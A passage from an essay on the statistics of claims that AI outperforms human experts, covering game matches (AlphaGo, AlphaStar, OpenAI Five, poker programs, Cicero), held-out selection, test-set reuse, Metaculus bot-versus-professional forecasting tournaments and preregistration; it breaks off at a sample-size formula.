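Chen and colleagues found only 19 prospective randomized trials of language models among their 4,609 studies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed studies of clinicians working with these models and found that the combination didn't always beat the AI alone. The quality of medical documentation improved with AI, but about 26% to 36% of it still contained factual errors, so a study that reported only quality would omit the more worrying result. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend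 preregistered trials in several hospitals, with a shared set of main outcomes that prioritizes safety and errors.

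## Match series, opponents and rules in games

A match between an AI and a champion has a clear winner, and both sides play the same game. But these comparisons tend to be weak in other ways, because the match may last only two games and organizers often change the rules so that the AI can take part.

### What a short match can show

Suppose an AI and a human expert are equally good, with no draws and independent results. A five-game match then has 32 equally likely sequences of wins and losses. The AI wins all five games in one sequence and exactly four in five others, so its chance of winning at least four is 6/32, or 19%. Its chance of winning at least ten games out of eleven is 12/2,048, or 0.6%. These figures are for a side named in advance, and the chance that either side wins at least four of five is twice as high, 38%.

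| Score | Chance of doing this well if players are equal | 95% interval for the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2–0 | 25% | 16% to 100% |
| 4–1 | 19% | 28% to 99% |
| 5–0 | 3% | 48% to 100% |
| 10–1 | 0.6% | 59% to nearly 100% |

A short match can reveal a large difference in skill but not a small one. An AI that beats a champion 60% of the time would need about 190 games to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, and few champions would agree to play that many.

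### Stopping while ahead

The figures in the table assume that the number of games doesn't depend on the results. Suppose a developer checks the score after every game and ends the match as soon as the AI has a score that an equal player would have less than a 5% chance of matching or beating. The developer could stop at 5–0, 7–1, 9–2 or 10–3, for example. If the players are equal, the AI will reach such a score within 20 games about 10% of the time, compared with 2% if the developer checks only after the twentieth game. With no limit on the number of games, the AI will eventually reach such a score even if the players are equal.

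A best-of-three match can also end early, but this is not a problem if everyone knows the rule beforehand, because the probability calculations can include it.

Reporting one series out of several also inflates the result, just as picking one programming contest out of many does. An AI that plays three five-game series against equally strong opponents has a 46% chance of winning at least one of them 4–1 or better.

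### AlphaGo and Deep Blue

AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. The match was fixed at five games, so nobody could stop it while AlphaGo was ahead. The score alone is still weak evidence that AlphaGo was the better player. An AI that wins 80% of its games has a 41% chance of finishing exactly 4–1, and an equal player has a 16% chance, so the score is only 2.6 times as likely for the stronger player.

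Later evidence was much stronger. AlphaGo also beat the champion Ke Jie in 2017, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026), human players now study its games for new ideas. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research showing that people have improved at Go by learning from superhuman programs.

Similarly, in chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by only 3½ to 2½, a margin that two equal players could easily produce, but chess programs have since become far stronger than any human. AI is now almost certainly better than people at both games, which shows that a claim can be true even if an early test of it was weak.

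### AlphaStar's ten wins and one loss

In December 2018 AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), by 5–0 each. A program evenly matched with them would win all ten games about once in a thousand tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the record.

The playing conditions are a more serious concern. DeepMind's announcement of the results, *AlphaStar* (2019), reports that every game was on the same map, with both sides playing Protoss, one of the game's three races. TLO, one of the two professional opponents, normally played Zerg. AlphaStar could observe all visible units across the map at once, while a human has to move a camera. The program averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either professional, but DeepMind later added that its bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster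 than theirs.

DeepMind then trained a version that had to use a camera, and MaNa beat it in an exhibition game. This loss is weak evidence that the camera mattered. Even if the interface had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 11 chance that the only loss in 11 games came in the camera game. The new version had also trained for only seven days. DeepMind concluded from its internal ratings that AlphaStar succeeded because of better decisions, not its interface. But DeepMind's later paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, reports that using the camera view reduced performance.

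*Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) combines these games into a 10–1 record for "AlphaStar Final", with an interval of 58.7% to 99.7% for its win rate. But one version of AlphaStar won the ten games, another lost the one, and AlphaStar Final was a third version that DeepMind tested later.

That later test was much better designed. AlphaStar Final played anonymously on the game's public ladder, where the matchmaking system chose its opponents from players who had agreed to take part. It had to use the in-game camera, and DeepMind limited its rate of actions more strictly. The test covered all three races, with 30 games for each. Vinyals and colleagues reported all three ratings, not just the best: 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg.

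These ratings put AlphaStar above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. A claim that AI beats the best players depends on the roughly 180 people still above it. The team checked its rating method on TLO's latest 200 games and got 6,334, slightly higher than any of AlphaStar's three ratings. With only 30 games per race, each AlphaStar rating has a standard error of at least 130 points, so the test can't show whether TLO or the Protoss version was better, even though the 5–0 result a year earlier had suggested a huge gap.

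An earlier ladder test of a half-trained version ended after 50 of its planned 60 games because the program's anonymity had been compromised. Its rating was still rising, so stopping early probably made it look weaker than it was.

### OpenAI Five's restricted rules

In April 2019 OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a game between teams of five, beat the world champions OG 2–0. Equal teams would give that result to a named side a quarter of the time, but the program had a much longer record. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list 24 games against strong human teams:

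| Date | Opponents | Program's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Internal and audience teams | 4–0 |
| August 2018 | Commentators, Team Secret and two teams at The International | 3–5 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| April 2019 | OG | 2–0 |

*Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives OpenAI Five's professional record as 8–0, which leaves out all five losses. It is reasonable to disregard games from 2018, because the program was still training and improving. But starting the count after the last loss selects the winning streak post hoc. The streak is still convincing, because if the teams were equal, the AI would win 12 in a row somewhere in 24 games less than 0.2% of the time.

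These wins support a claim only about a restricted version of Dota 2. Players normally choose from 117 characters, called heroes, but OpenAI Five supported only 17, which reduced the number of possible five-hero teams from about 168 million to 6,188. OpenAI also removed several items that let a player control more than one unit, and simple scripts handled some of the program's decisions, such as what to buy. Both teams faced the same restrictions on heroes and items, but the AI had trained for this version, while the professionals had mostly played the full game.

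OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days. The program won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, sometimes before play began, but excluding those games lowers its win rate only to 99.0%.

The 99.4% figure is a share of games, but both Berner and colleagues and Vinyals and colleagues misreport it as a share of players. Only 29 teams, about 0.9%, beat the AI, but they won 42 games between them. If the AI had had the same small risk of losing every game, nearly all its losses would probably have been to different teams. The repeat wins suggest that a few teams were much stronger than the rest or had found a method that worked more than once, although teams that played many games also had more chances to win.

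### Removing luck from poker

Luck is a bigger problem in poker because of the cards. Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of two forced opening bets. On this scale, professionals consider a lead of 50 sizable, and a player who folds every hand in the two-player game loses 750. Even 80,000 hands may be too few to distinguish two players of clearly different skill. One solution is to play more hands. The program Libratus beat four professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017, according to Fortune (2019).

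Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, removed much of the luck instead. They used AIVAT, which estimates how good a player's position is before and after each card is dealt. If a card helps DeepStack more than the average card would have, AIVAT subtracts the difference from DeepStack's winnings. It makes a similar correction for DeepStack's own random choices, such as when to bluff. These corrections average zero even if the estimates are poor, so they don't favor either side, but better estimates remove more noise.

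DeepStack won 492 per hand over 44,852 hands before the adjustment, with a 95% margin of error of 220. After the adjustment, it won 486 per hand, with a margin of 40. Reaching that precision without the adjustment would have taken about 30 times as many hands.

The adjustment could change who won an individual player's match. The professional who finished first won 515 per hand from DeepStack in actual chips but lost 70 per hand after the adjustment. The players knew before they started that adjusted scores would determine the prizes, which should ease the suspicion that a reversal like this might raise.

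DeepStack's human sample was still flawed. The team asked 33 professionals to play 3,000 hands each, and only 11 did, one of them after the deadline. Those 11 lost an average of 394 per hand. The other 22 lost 742, about as much as if they had folded every time. Only the top three finishers received a prize, so players who were far behind had little reason to concentrate or continue. Including those who quit may therefore exaggerate DeepStack's lead over professionals who are trying to win, but leaving them out could understate its lead over the whole group if the players who quit were weaker. DeepStack was far ahead either way, and it beat ten of the 11 finishers by a significant margin.

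Opponents had better incentives against Pluribus, a later program for six-player poker. Thirteen professionals took turns playing against it, five at a time, for 10,000 hands. All were paid per hand, at a higher rate for better results. Pluribus won an adjusted 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. The one-sided p-value was 0.028, but a two-sided test would have given about 0.056, so the evidence from this experiment was borderline. In a second experiment, two other professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and the program won by 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. Combining the two experiments gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.002.

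Pluribus beat the 13 professionals as a group, but the first experiment couldn't show whether any one of them was as good as Pluribus. Adjusting a player's results for luck requires knowing how likely the player was to make each possible choice, which nobody knows for a human.

### Cicero and the minimum number of games

Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, played 40 games in an anonymous online league in 2022. Meta reports that Cicero scored more than double the average of its 82 human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

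The minimum number of games affects the ranking because an average over two games is much noisier than an average over 40. Suppose every game has one winner among seven players, and an AI wins two games in seven, twice the average player's rate. Of the average players who play just two games, 27% will win at least one, which gives them a win rate of at least 50% and places them above the AI, although they are worse at the game. If average players had to complete 20 games to be ranked, only about 6% would finish above it.

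A low minimum therefore probably lowered Cicero's rank. But it also added many occasional players to the comparison group, which makes a high percentile easier to reach, as in the Metaculus Cup. The minimum should be fixed before anyone sees the rankings, because moving it can change an entrant's position without any new games. Gizmodo reports that Cicero also came first of 21 participants in an eight-game tournament, but the 40-game average is better evidence.

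### Opponents who look for weaknesses

AlphaStar and Cicero played anonymously against people, most of whom had no reason to think they were facing an AI. Such a test measures an AI's average win rate against the opponents it happens to meet. Opponents who search for a weakness are harder to withstand, because the result then depends on the AI's win rate against the strategy that works best against it.

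Suppose an AI wins 99% of games against 99 playing styles and 3% against a hundredth. If opponents choose among the 100 styles at random, the AI wins 98% of the time. If someone discovers the hundredth style and everyone starts using it, the AI wins 3%. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their ladder test didn't directly measure how AlphaStar would cope with repeated attempts to exploit it. Within its training league, they found about three million cycles in which program A usually beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Nearly all of these cycles involved programs trained specifically to find weaknesses.

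In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to exploit the Go program KataGo. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They didn't play Go well, but they tricked KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts could learn the method and use it without a computer's help, so humans can beat KataGo even though it is better than any human at ordinary Go. Training KataGo against such attacks didn't remove the weakness.

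Developers can look for weaknesses themselves. Moravčík and colleagues tested DeepStack against a program that had access to DeepStack's action probabilities and used them to search for the best immediate reply. The same method had won more than 3 big blinds per hand from each of four older poker programs, but it lost at least 0.35 big blinds per hand to DeepStack. The result is encouraging, though a more thorough search could still find a weakness.

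### Two recent matches

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes a 20-game match in Fog of War chess, a version in which players can't see all of their opponent's pieces. The program, Obscuro, beat the top-ranked player on chess.com 16–4. The two-sided p-value was 0.012, and the 95% interval for Obscuro's win rate was 56% to 94%. The match took two days, so the human had a night to study the first ten games. This tests resistance to exploitation better than an anonymous match would, but one night is a short time to find a weakness.

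The strongest human players of Generals.io, an online strategy game, had many more chances to learn. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the AI won 189–67 against a player whom the community considers the best ever, and 32–18 against another top player. The researchers extended both records beyond the original test period. If they did so after seeing the scores, the second result would be doubtful, because its p-value of 0.032 is not far below the usual 0.05 threshold. The first result is too lopsided for the choice of stopping point to explain. The AI won 74% of those 256 games, even though its opponent could have learned from every one. However, nobody appears to have trained a program to search for the AI's weaknesses, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues did with KataGo.

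## Choosing the AI system on one set of questions and testing it on another

A second test on new questions removes the winner's curse without anyone having to estimate its size. This is held-out selection, and it has three steps:

1. Before looking at any results, divide the questions at random into a selection set and a test set.
2. Score every entrant on the selection set and choose the best one.
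3. Score the chosen entrant and the experts on the test set, and report only those scores.

Luck on the selection questions helped the system win, but that luck doesn't carry over to the test questions. The system's test score equals its true performance plus a new chance error, which averages zero because the test questions were not used to choose the system. This holds however many systems were compared and however much their true performance varies.

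Among the 50 unequal systems described earlier, the winner's average score would fall from 84.6% to 77.3% on new questions. A held-out score tends to understate how well the best available AI performs, because the chosen system often isn't the best one. It is still the right figure for someone deciding whether to use the AI, because they too have to choose a system without knowing which is best.

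The method fails if the same lucky guess can raise a system's score on both sets. If one question about an epidemic is in the selection set and a closely related one is in the test set, a system that guessed right about the epidemic gains on both. Related questions should therefore go into the same set. The method also fails if a developer who dislikes the test result tries the runner-up or draws a new split, because the developer is then using the test set for selection too.

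### The cost of splitting

Splitting leaves fewer questions for each job. With 200 questions in total, the 50 unequal systems would give these average results:

| Selection questions | Test questions | True accuracy of chosen system | Standard error of test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 76.0% | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 100 | 77.3% | 4.2 points |
| 150 | 50 | 78.0% | 5.9 points |
| 200 | 0 | 78.4% | – |

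Using more of the 200 questions for selection leads to a better system, but the gains soon become small, and the test score gets much noisier because fewer questions are left for testing. Someone who trusted the assumptions behind shrinkage could use all 200 questions both to choose the system and to estimate its score, and the estimate would typically be off by only 2.6 points. Testing on held-out questions gives a less precise estimate, but it doesn't depend on those assumptions.

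Using separate questions to choose the AI system is easier in comparisons with experts, because the experts only have to answer the test questions. AI systems can usually answer hundreds of extra questions cheaply. If the experts have time for 100 questions, the evaluator can use all 100 for the test and choose the AI system using other questions.

### Cross-fitting and repeated splits

Cross-fitting uses every question for both choosing and testing. The evaluator chooses a system on the first half of the questions and tests it on the second, then repeats this with the halves swapped and averages the two test scores. With 200 questions, this reduces the standard error from 4.2 points to roughly 3.

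The two halves may choose different systems, so the average describes the procedure of picking the top scorer on 100 questions and may not describe any single system. It also slightly underestimates the score of a system chosen on all 200 questions, which would average 78.4% instead of 77.3%. Splitting the questions into ten parts and choosing on nine of them each time nearly removes that difference.

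Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, developed a related method for prompts. Developers often let a program write many prompts, try them on benchmark questions and refine the best ones, which inflates the winning prompt's score on those questions. Their method, SIREN, begins after the search has ended with a fixed shortlist, and it uses questions that played no part in the search:

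1. Split these questions at random into two halves.
2. Score every prompt on the first half and turn the scores into weights, with higher weights for better prompts.
3. Score the prompts on the second half and take the weighted average.
4. Repeat with ten random splits and average the results.

When two prompts are nearly tied, a single question can change which one wins, and this makes confidence intervals unreliable. SIREN therefore uses weights instead of picking one winner. In a simulation, 95% confidence intervals contained the right value only 89.8% of the time when a single winner was picked near a tie. With weights, the figure stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

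Zhang and colleagues tested the method on math and law questions with 11 open-weight models, two search methods and four search budgets, making 176 combinations. They compared each reported score with a reference value and checked whether it correctly showed if tuning had improved on the default prompt.

| Questions and search method | Best prompt, same questions | Best prompt, ten held-out splits | SIREN |
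|---|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Math, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The figures are average differences from the reference in percentage points. DSPy is a program that optimizes prompts. SIREN correctly indicated whether tuning had helped in 167 of the 176 cases, compared with 109 for the best prompt's score on the same questions.

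These results exaggerate SIREN's advantage because the reference value uses SIREN's own weighting. The weights are also nearly equal, with a prompt that scores 50% getting only about 11% more weight than one that scores 40%, so the reference is close to the plain average of the shortlist. A developer who uses the best prompt should expect to do better than that average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps combine estimation error with differences between the reporting rules.

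The gap between the first two columns, which is 0.7 to 0.9 points in every row, is a better guide to the winner's curse because both columns concern the best prompt. For the model Yi-1.5, the best prompt from one search scored 21.4% on the math questions, compared with 19.6% for the default prompt. The study counts this as a false improvement because the reference value was 19.3%. But the best prompt averaged 21.1% over the ten held-out splits, which suggests that choosing it helped.

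### Why a test set wears out

A test set stops being held out once developers use its scores to improve their systems. This can inflate scores more than picking the best of many finished systems, because each score reveals a little about the answers, and developers can combine that information in later entries.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a leaderboard shows every entry's exact score. Someone submits 200 sets of random answers. The best will score about 54%. About half will score above 50%, and combining those by majority vote on each question will produce an entry that scores about 60%, although the same method would get only 50% right on new questions.

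Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described this attack in 2015, along with a defense called the Ladder. Under the Ladder, the leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of five points, random answers would rarely change the displayed score, so the attacker would have almost nothing to combine. Blum and Hardt proved that under this rule the error in the best displayed score grows only slowly with the number of entries. But the leaderboard also hides real improvements smaller than the margin.

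In the same year, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, a method for protecting test questions that developers consult while building a system. Developers can use a training set freely but can reach the holdout set only through a program. If a system scores about the same on both sets, the program returns the training score, which reveals very little about the holdout questions. If the scores differ clearly, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. In a simulation where no system could truly exceed 50%, ordinary reuse of a holdout set gave a score of about 63%, and the program prevented this inflation. The program stops protecting the holdout set after a certain number of clear differences. Both defenses work best with thousands of questions, and few comparisons with experts have that many.

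In practice, reuse seems to have done less harm than these examples suggest. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had been using for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models stayed in much the same order, and those with the best old scores tended to lose the least. If reuse had caused the drop, the best models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most opportunity to learn from the old tests. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

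Part of the ImageNet drop was a selection effect. The team had tried to match the new images to the old ones by how often people agreed with their labels, but it estimated this from a limited number of ratings, so some new images seemed clear only by chance. Logan Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this in 2020 and found that only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues also found little overfitting in more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one set of data and a hidden set decides the final ranking. These findings are reassuring about large tests and developers who are honestly trying to build better systems, but less so about a test of 50 or 100 questions, where chance differences are much larger.

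### How Metaculus chooses its bot team

Forecasting tournaments can avoid reuse because each season has new questions. Metaculus has used held-out selection in all six of its matches between bots and professional forecasters. It published its first method in 2024, before the outcomes of all the questions were known:

1. Rank the bots using only questions that the professionals didn't answer.
2. Form teams of different sizes from the top ten, and keep the team whose median forecast did best on those same questions.
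3. Compare that team's median with the professionals' median once, on the questions both sides answered.

Trying ten team sizes does not bias the comparison here, because the choice of size does not use the shared questions. Making only one comparison also avoids the multiple comparisons problem.

Some results were already known when Metaculus published the method. Bots that had answered everything had scores on shared questions with a total weight of 47, out of an eventual 113, and those scores had put mf-bot-3 ahead of the professionals. By the end of the tournament, the professionals were ahead of all 34 bots that had answered more than half of the shared questions.

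Metaculus gave correlated questions less weight, both in choosing the team and in the final comparison. About 60% of the questions had weights between 0.4 and 0.6. With this weighting, one bot that had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms rose from 13th to 6th because they counted as only 1.5 questions, while another bot fell from 18th to 36th. The significance test also used the total weight instead of the number of questions, which widened the confidence intervals.

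Metaculus compared this test, a weighted t-test, with a bootstrap and chose the t-test because it was more cautious. The bootstrap gave narrower intervals and was unreliable for bots with few answers. For a bot with a total weight of only five questions, the t-test gave an interval from −115 to 130, while the bootstrap gave −4 to 10.

In the third quarter of 2024, the rule picked nine of the 55 bots. In *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, Liptay (2024) reported that this team scored −11.3 against the professionals. A forecaster would get roughly the same score by randomly saying 28% or 72% when the true probability was always 50%. Metaculus later found a calculation error and said that a ten-bot team had done best on the selection questions, but that this made no material difference.

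Liptay also departed slightly from the published plan by ranking bots by the lower end of the confidence interval instead of by their average score divided by its margin of error. The two methods can produce different rankings. For example, a bot with 10 ± 5 ranks above a bot with 6 ± 2 by lower end (5 versus 4) but below it by ratio (2 versus 3). Both methods used only the selection questions, so there is no obvious way the change could have favored either side in the final comparison.

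In the fourth quarter, the same rule picked a one-bot team, pgodzinai, which scored 29.0 on the selection questions, compared with 28.4 for the two-bot team. The entrant therefore changed from the median of nine bots to a single bot, partly because of a small difference that could easily have been luck.

Metaculus has used a simpler rule since the first quarter of 2025. The team consists of the ten bots with the highest total scores on the selection questions. According to Wilson and Bash, Metaculus decided on this change before it knew the results.

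The spring 2026 match shows why the selection questions have to be separate from the test questions. The top ten bots on all 297 questions included cassi and jonahSingerbot, while the top ten on the selection questions alone had laertes and nostreambot instead. Cassi and jonahSingerbot were among the six best bots on the 99 shared questions, so choosing the team by the full ranking would have included them partly for doing well on the test itself. Only six of the ten bots Metaculus chose were among the ten best on the shared questions.

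### The six results

The table shows the bot team's average score against the professionals in each match. Negative scores mean that the professionals were more accurate.

| Season | Bots in team | Shared questions | Score | 95% interval | Yes-or-no questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 9 | 113 (weighted) | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 1 | 96 (weighted) | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | −8.9 |
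| First quarter 2025 | 10 | 96 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | −9.8 |
| Second quarter 2025 | 10 | 93 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | −14.8 |
| Spring 2026 | 10 | 99 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | −2.51 |
| Summer 2026 | 10 | – | −0.26 | About −6.5 to 6 | – |

The summer interval is implied by Wilson's p-value of 0.935. The professionals finished ahead all six times, and three of the intervals exclude zero.

The first four results are too noisy to establish a trend, though they seem to show the bots falling further behind. Metaculus pointed out that the bots' true score might have been −15 throughout. If so, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 30% of the time.

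The change in question types also explains much of the apparent decline. The 2024 matches had only yes-or-no questions, and Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in 2025. In the first quarter of that year, the bots scored −37.5 on multiple-choice questions but only −9.8 on yes-or-no questions, which is close to their 2024 results.

### What the series shows about progress

The improvement between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is much too large to be luck. The two scores differ by 18.8 points, with a standard error of about 4.7. Metaculus used the same selection rule both times, so the 2024 changes to the rule can't explain the improvement either.

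The mix of question types can't explain the difference in the bots' scores between the two matches either. Multiple-choice questions, the bots' weakest type, made up 18% of the shared questions in the earlier match and 9% in the later one. If the bots had kept their spring 2026 score on each type but faced the earlier mix, their overall score would have been about −1.6 instead of −1.25.

Other differences between the matches are harder to rule out. The professionals had two days for each question in the earlier match and three in the later one, while the bots forecast near the end of that period. A professional who answered early and didn't update would have had older news than the bots. The later questions may also have been easier to research or depended less on skill. But these differences would need to have had a large effect to explain the bots' gain of nearly 19 points.

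The forecasts of the two sides also became more alike. The standard deviation of the score difference on a single question fell from about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025 to about 18 in spring 2026, which is why the spring interval is so narrow. The bots may have learned to forecast more like professionals, or the professionals may have used AI in their research. Metaculus suggested in 2025 that better AI tools might be helping the professionals, but those it asked thought that learning to work as a team had helped more.

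If the human forecasters improved, the series would understate the bots' progress. Metaculus ran a simple bot based on GPT-4o in each of the first four tournaments, and it finished 4th of 55, 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. This suggests that the other bots were improving while the gap to the professionals stayed wide. The evidence is imperfect because the underlying model, the prompt and the number of rivals all changed.

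The 2024 results are the hardest to compare with the rest. Besides the changes in team size and question types, in the fourth quarter Metaculus gave the professionals somewhat harder questions than the ones it used to choose the bots. A different bot might have done better on the harder questions, though the difference in difficulty doesn't bias the chosen bot's score on them. By the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus was drawing the professionals' questions at random from each week's bot questions, so the two sets should differ only by chance.

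Even with random sampling, luck can carry over from one set to the other, because both cover the same months. A bot that happened to be right about whether a war would spread, for example, could gain points on many questions in both sets, which would favor the chosen bots. Metaculus could avoid this by choosing the team on one season's questions and testing it in the next, much as it picks the professionals for their past records. But developers keep updating their bots, so a team chosen on last season's results might be weaker.

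The best estimate of the remaining gap combines the two 2026 matches. Their precision-weighted average is about −1.0, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 2.1. At the lower end, the bots would give a probability of about 67% to outcomes that the professionals put at 70%. The bots improved by only one point from spring to summer, and Wilson reports a p-value of 0.784 for that change, so it is no evidence that they are still catching up.

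## Preregistering a claim that AI beats experts

A preregistration is a public record of a study's hypothesis, data and analysis, which the researchers file before they know the results. Websites such as the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted store and timestamp the record, so readers can compare it with the published study and see which choices the researchers made in advance.

Suppose a company had registered the overall average as its main result for the spring 2026 match between bots and professionals. It could still publish the bots' lead on numeric questions, but readers would know this was a secondary figure. Without a registered plan, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had meant to test numeric questions all along.

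Such choices can greatly change a result. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting how often people will repost something on social media. With the same data, a researcher can report nearly 100% accuracy at predicting whether a post will get at least ten reposts, or report that the model explains only about 35% of the variation in the number of reposts. Because few posts reach ten reposts, always predicting "no" would also be very accurate.

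### What a registered plan can't repair

A preregistered plan can still be badly designed. If it names trainees as the comparator, the study will show only how the AI compares with trainees. An AI trained on the test answers will pass a preregistered test as easily as one that wasn't preregistered. Hofman and colleagues add that researchers can register a measure that has little to do with success in practice, or test cases unlike those the system will be used on.

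If the test already existed, the date on a plan is also weak evidence that the plan came before the results. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer acknowledge in *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) that a dishonest researcher can run a study first and register it afterwards. This is especially easy with AI, because a developer can privately run a public benchmark in an afternoon and register the comparison only if the AI wins. Forecasting contests largely avoid the problem, since nobody can score a forecast before the event. In other fields, an independent organizer can keep the questions secret until both sides have registered.

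### Proposals and reporting standards

Van Miltenburg and colleagues adapted psychologists' preregistration forms for research on language technology. The questions on the adapted forms cover the hypothesis, the measure, the data, the system's settings and the analysis. They also recommended registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the study whatever the results.

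Hofman and colleagues split preregistration into two steps, because developers can't describe a finished system before they build it. Before training, developers register the question, data, measure and baselines. Before testing, they register the finished model, any changes to the first plan and whether they have already looked at the test data. In a comparison with experts, developers could specify the experts and the scoring in the first step and the AI system in the second.

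They tried this with six doctoral students, who each built a model to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Each session lasted 90 minutes, including the forms and a closing interview. The researchers had to remind several students to commit to one approach. Without the reminder, those students would probably have tried others and kept whichever scored best. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, half of the six described steps that reused the test data. The trial was small and had no control group, but it suggests that people can fill in the form without understanding why the test data must stay untouched.

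Medicine has the most established rules. CONSORT-AI covers randomized trials of AI systems, STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, and TRIPOD-LLM covers language models in health care. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, the protocol for STARD-AI, argued that the lack of AI-specific guidance made studies hard to judge and compare. The general STARD checklist, which STARD-AI extends, asks researchers to separate thresholds they set in advance from those they explored later, which would expose a threshold chosen to match the doctors' results. But these standards only cover reporting, so a study can follow them without having a registered plan.

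*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers what evidence would have changed their conclusion about a model, and whether they put that interpretation on record beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. A developer who answers "no" to the second question still meets the reporting requirement. The first question is still useful, because a developer who can't name a result that would have counted against the claim hasn't really tested it.

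Published AI results often lack information much more basic than a preregistration. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. The paper's framework includes preregistration, but its automated system leaves the recording of most pre-test decisions to separate registries because published reports rarely contain them.

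### What researchers changed after registering

Several studies from 2026 show how much can change between the plan and the paper. The closest to a contest between AI and experts is *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026). In it, 25 configurations of language models, 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral students predicted which features of an academic paper, such as its field or number of authors, best indicate that it discusses racial or gender inequality.

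The plan was to score separately whether people picked the right features, ranked them correctly and got the direction of each effect right. The paper instead combines features and direction in one score. For the main task, in which everyone picked five of 13 features, the score is the number of correct features with the right direction minus the number of correct features with the wrong direction, all divided by five. Someone who picked all five correctly but got every direction wrong would have had a perfect score for features under the original plan, but gets −1, the lowest possible score, in the paper.

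The AI scored significantly higher than the humans on two of the four individual comparisons. On pairs of features that predict papers about racial inequality, it scored 0.400 and the humans 0.128 (p < 0.001). On single features for gender inequality, it scored 0.624 and the humans 0.578 (p = 0.026). Only the first result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.0125. Li and colleagues also found that the combined human prediction beat the combined AI prediction on one task (p = 0.023), but they added the group comparison after registering. They disclose all these changes, so readers can treat the human group's win as a hypothesis to test again.

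A choice can also remain open because the plan lists too many options. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) registered three measures of how varied a set of stories was, and the researchers picked the main one later to match earlier work. They published the other two in an appendix, which limits the harm. They also chose human ratings over automated ones after finding that language models favored stories by language models. That bias is a good reason to change a measure, but a pilot could have revealed it before registration.

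*IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether language models leave out important medical information, includes a table comparing each registered analysis with the one the researchers ran. For example, the plan excluded GPT-5.2's empty answers, but the analysis counted them as serious omissions. Under the registered rule, five of six models showed significant omission and GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08). The paper reports the result under both rules, so readers can see how the change affected it.

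The timing of a change to the plan also matters. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) lists five departures from its plan. The researchers adopted one of them, excluding inactive group members, after they had seen which results were which, and then used it for their headline sensitivity estimate. Filing the plan can also go wrong. For *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026), someone uploaded an old draft to a registry that doesn't allow replacements. The team had also saved a dated copy of the final plan in its code repository, and it published both versions.

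### How many questions a comparison needs

A plan should state the number of questions and the smallest gap they could reliably detect. For a paired comparison, the usual formula is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²,

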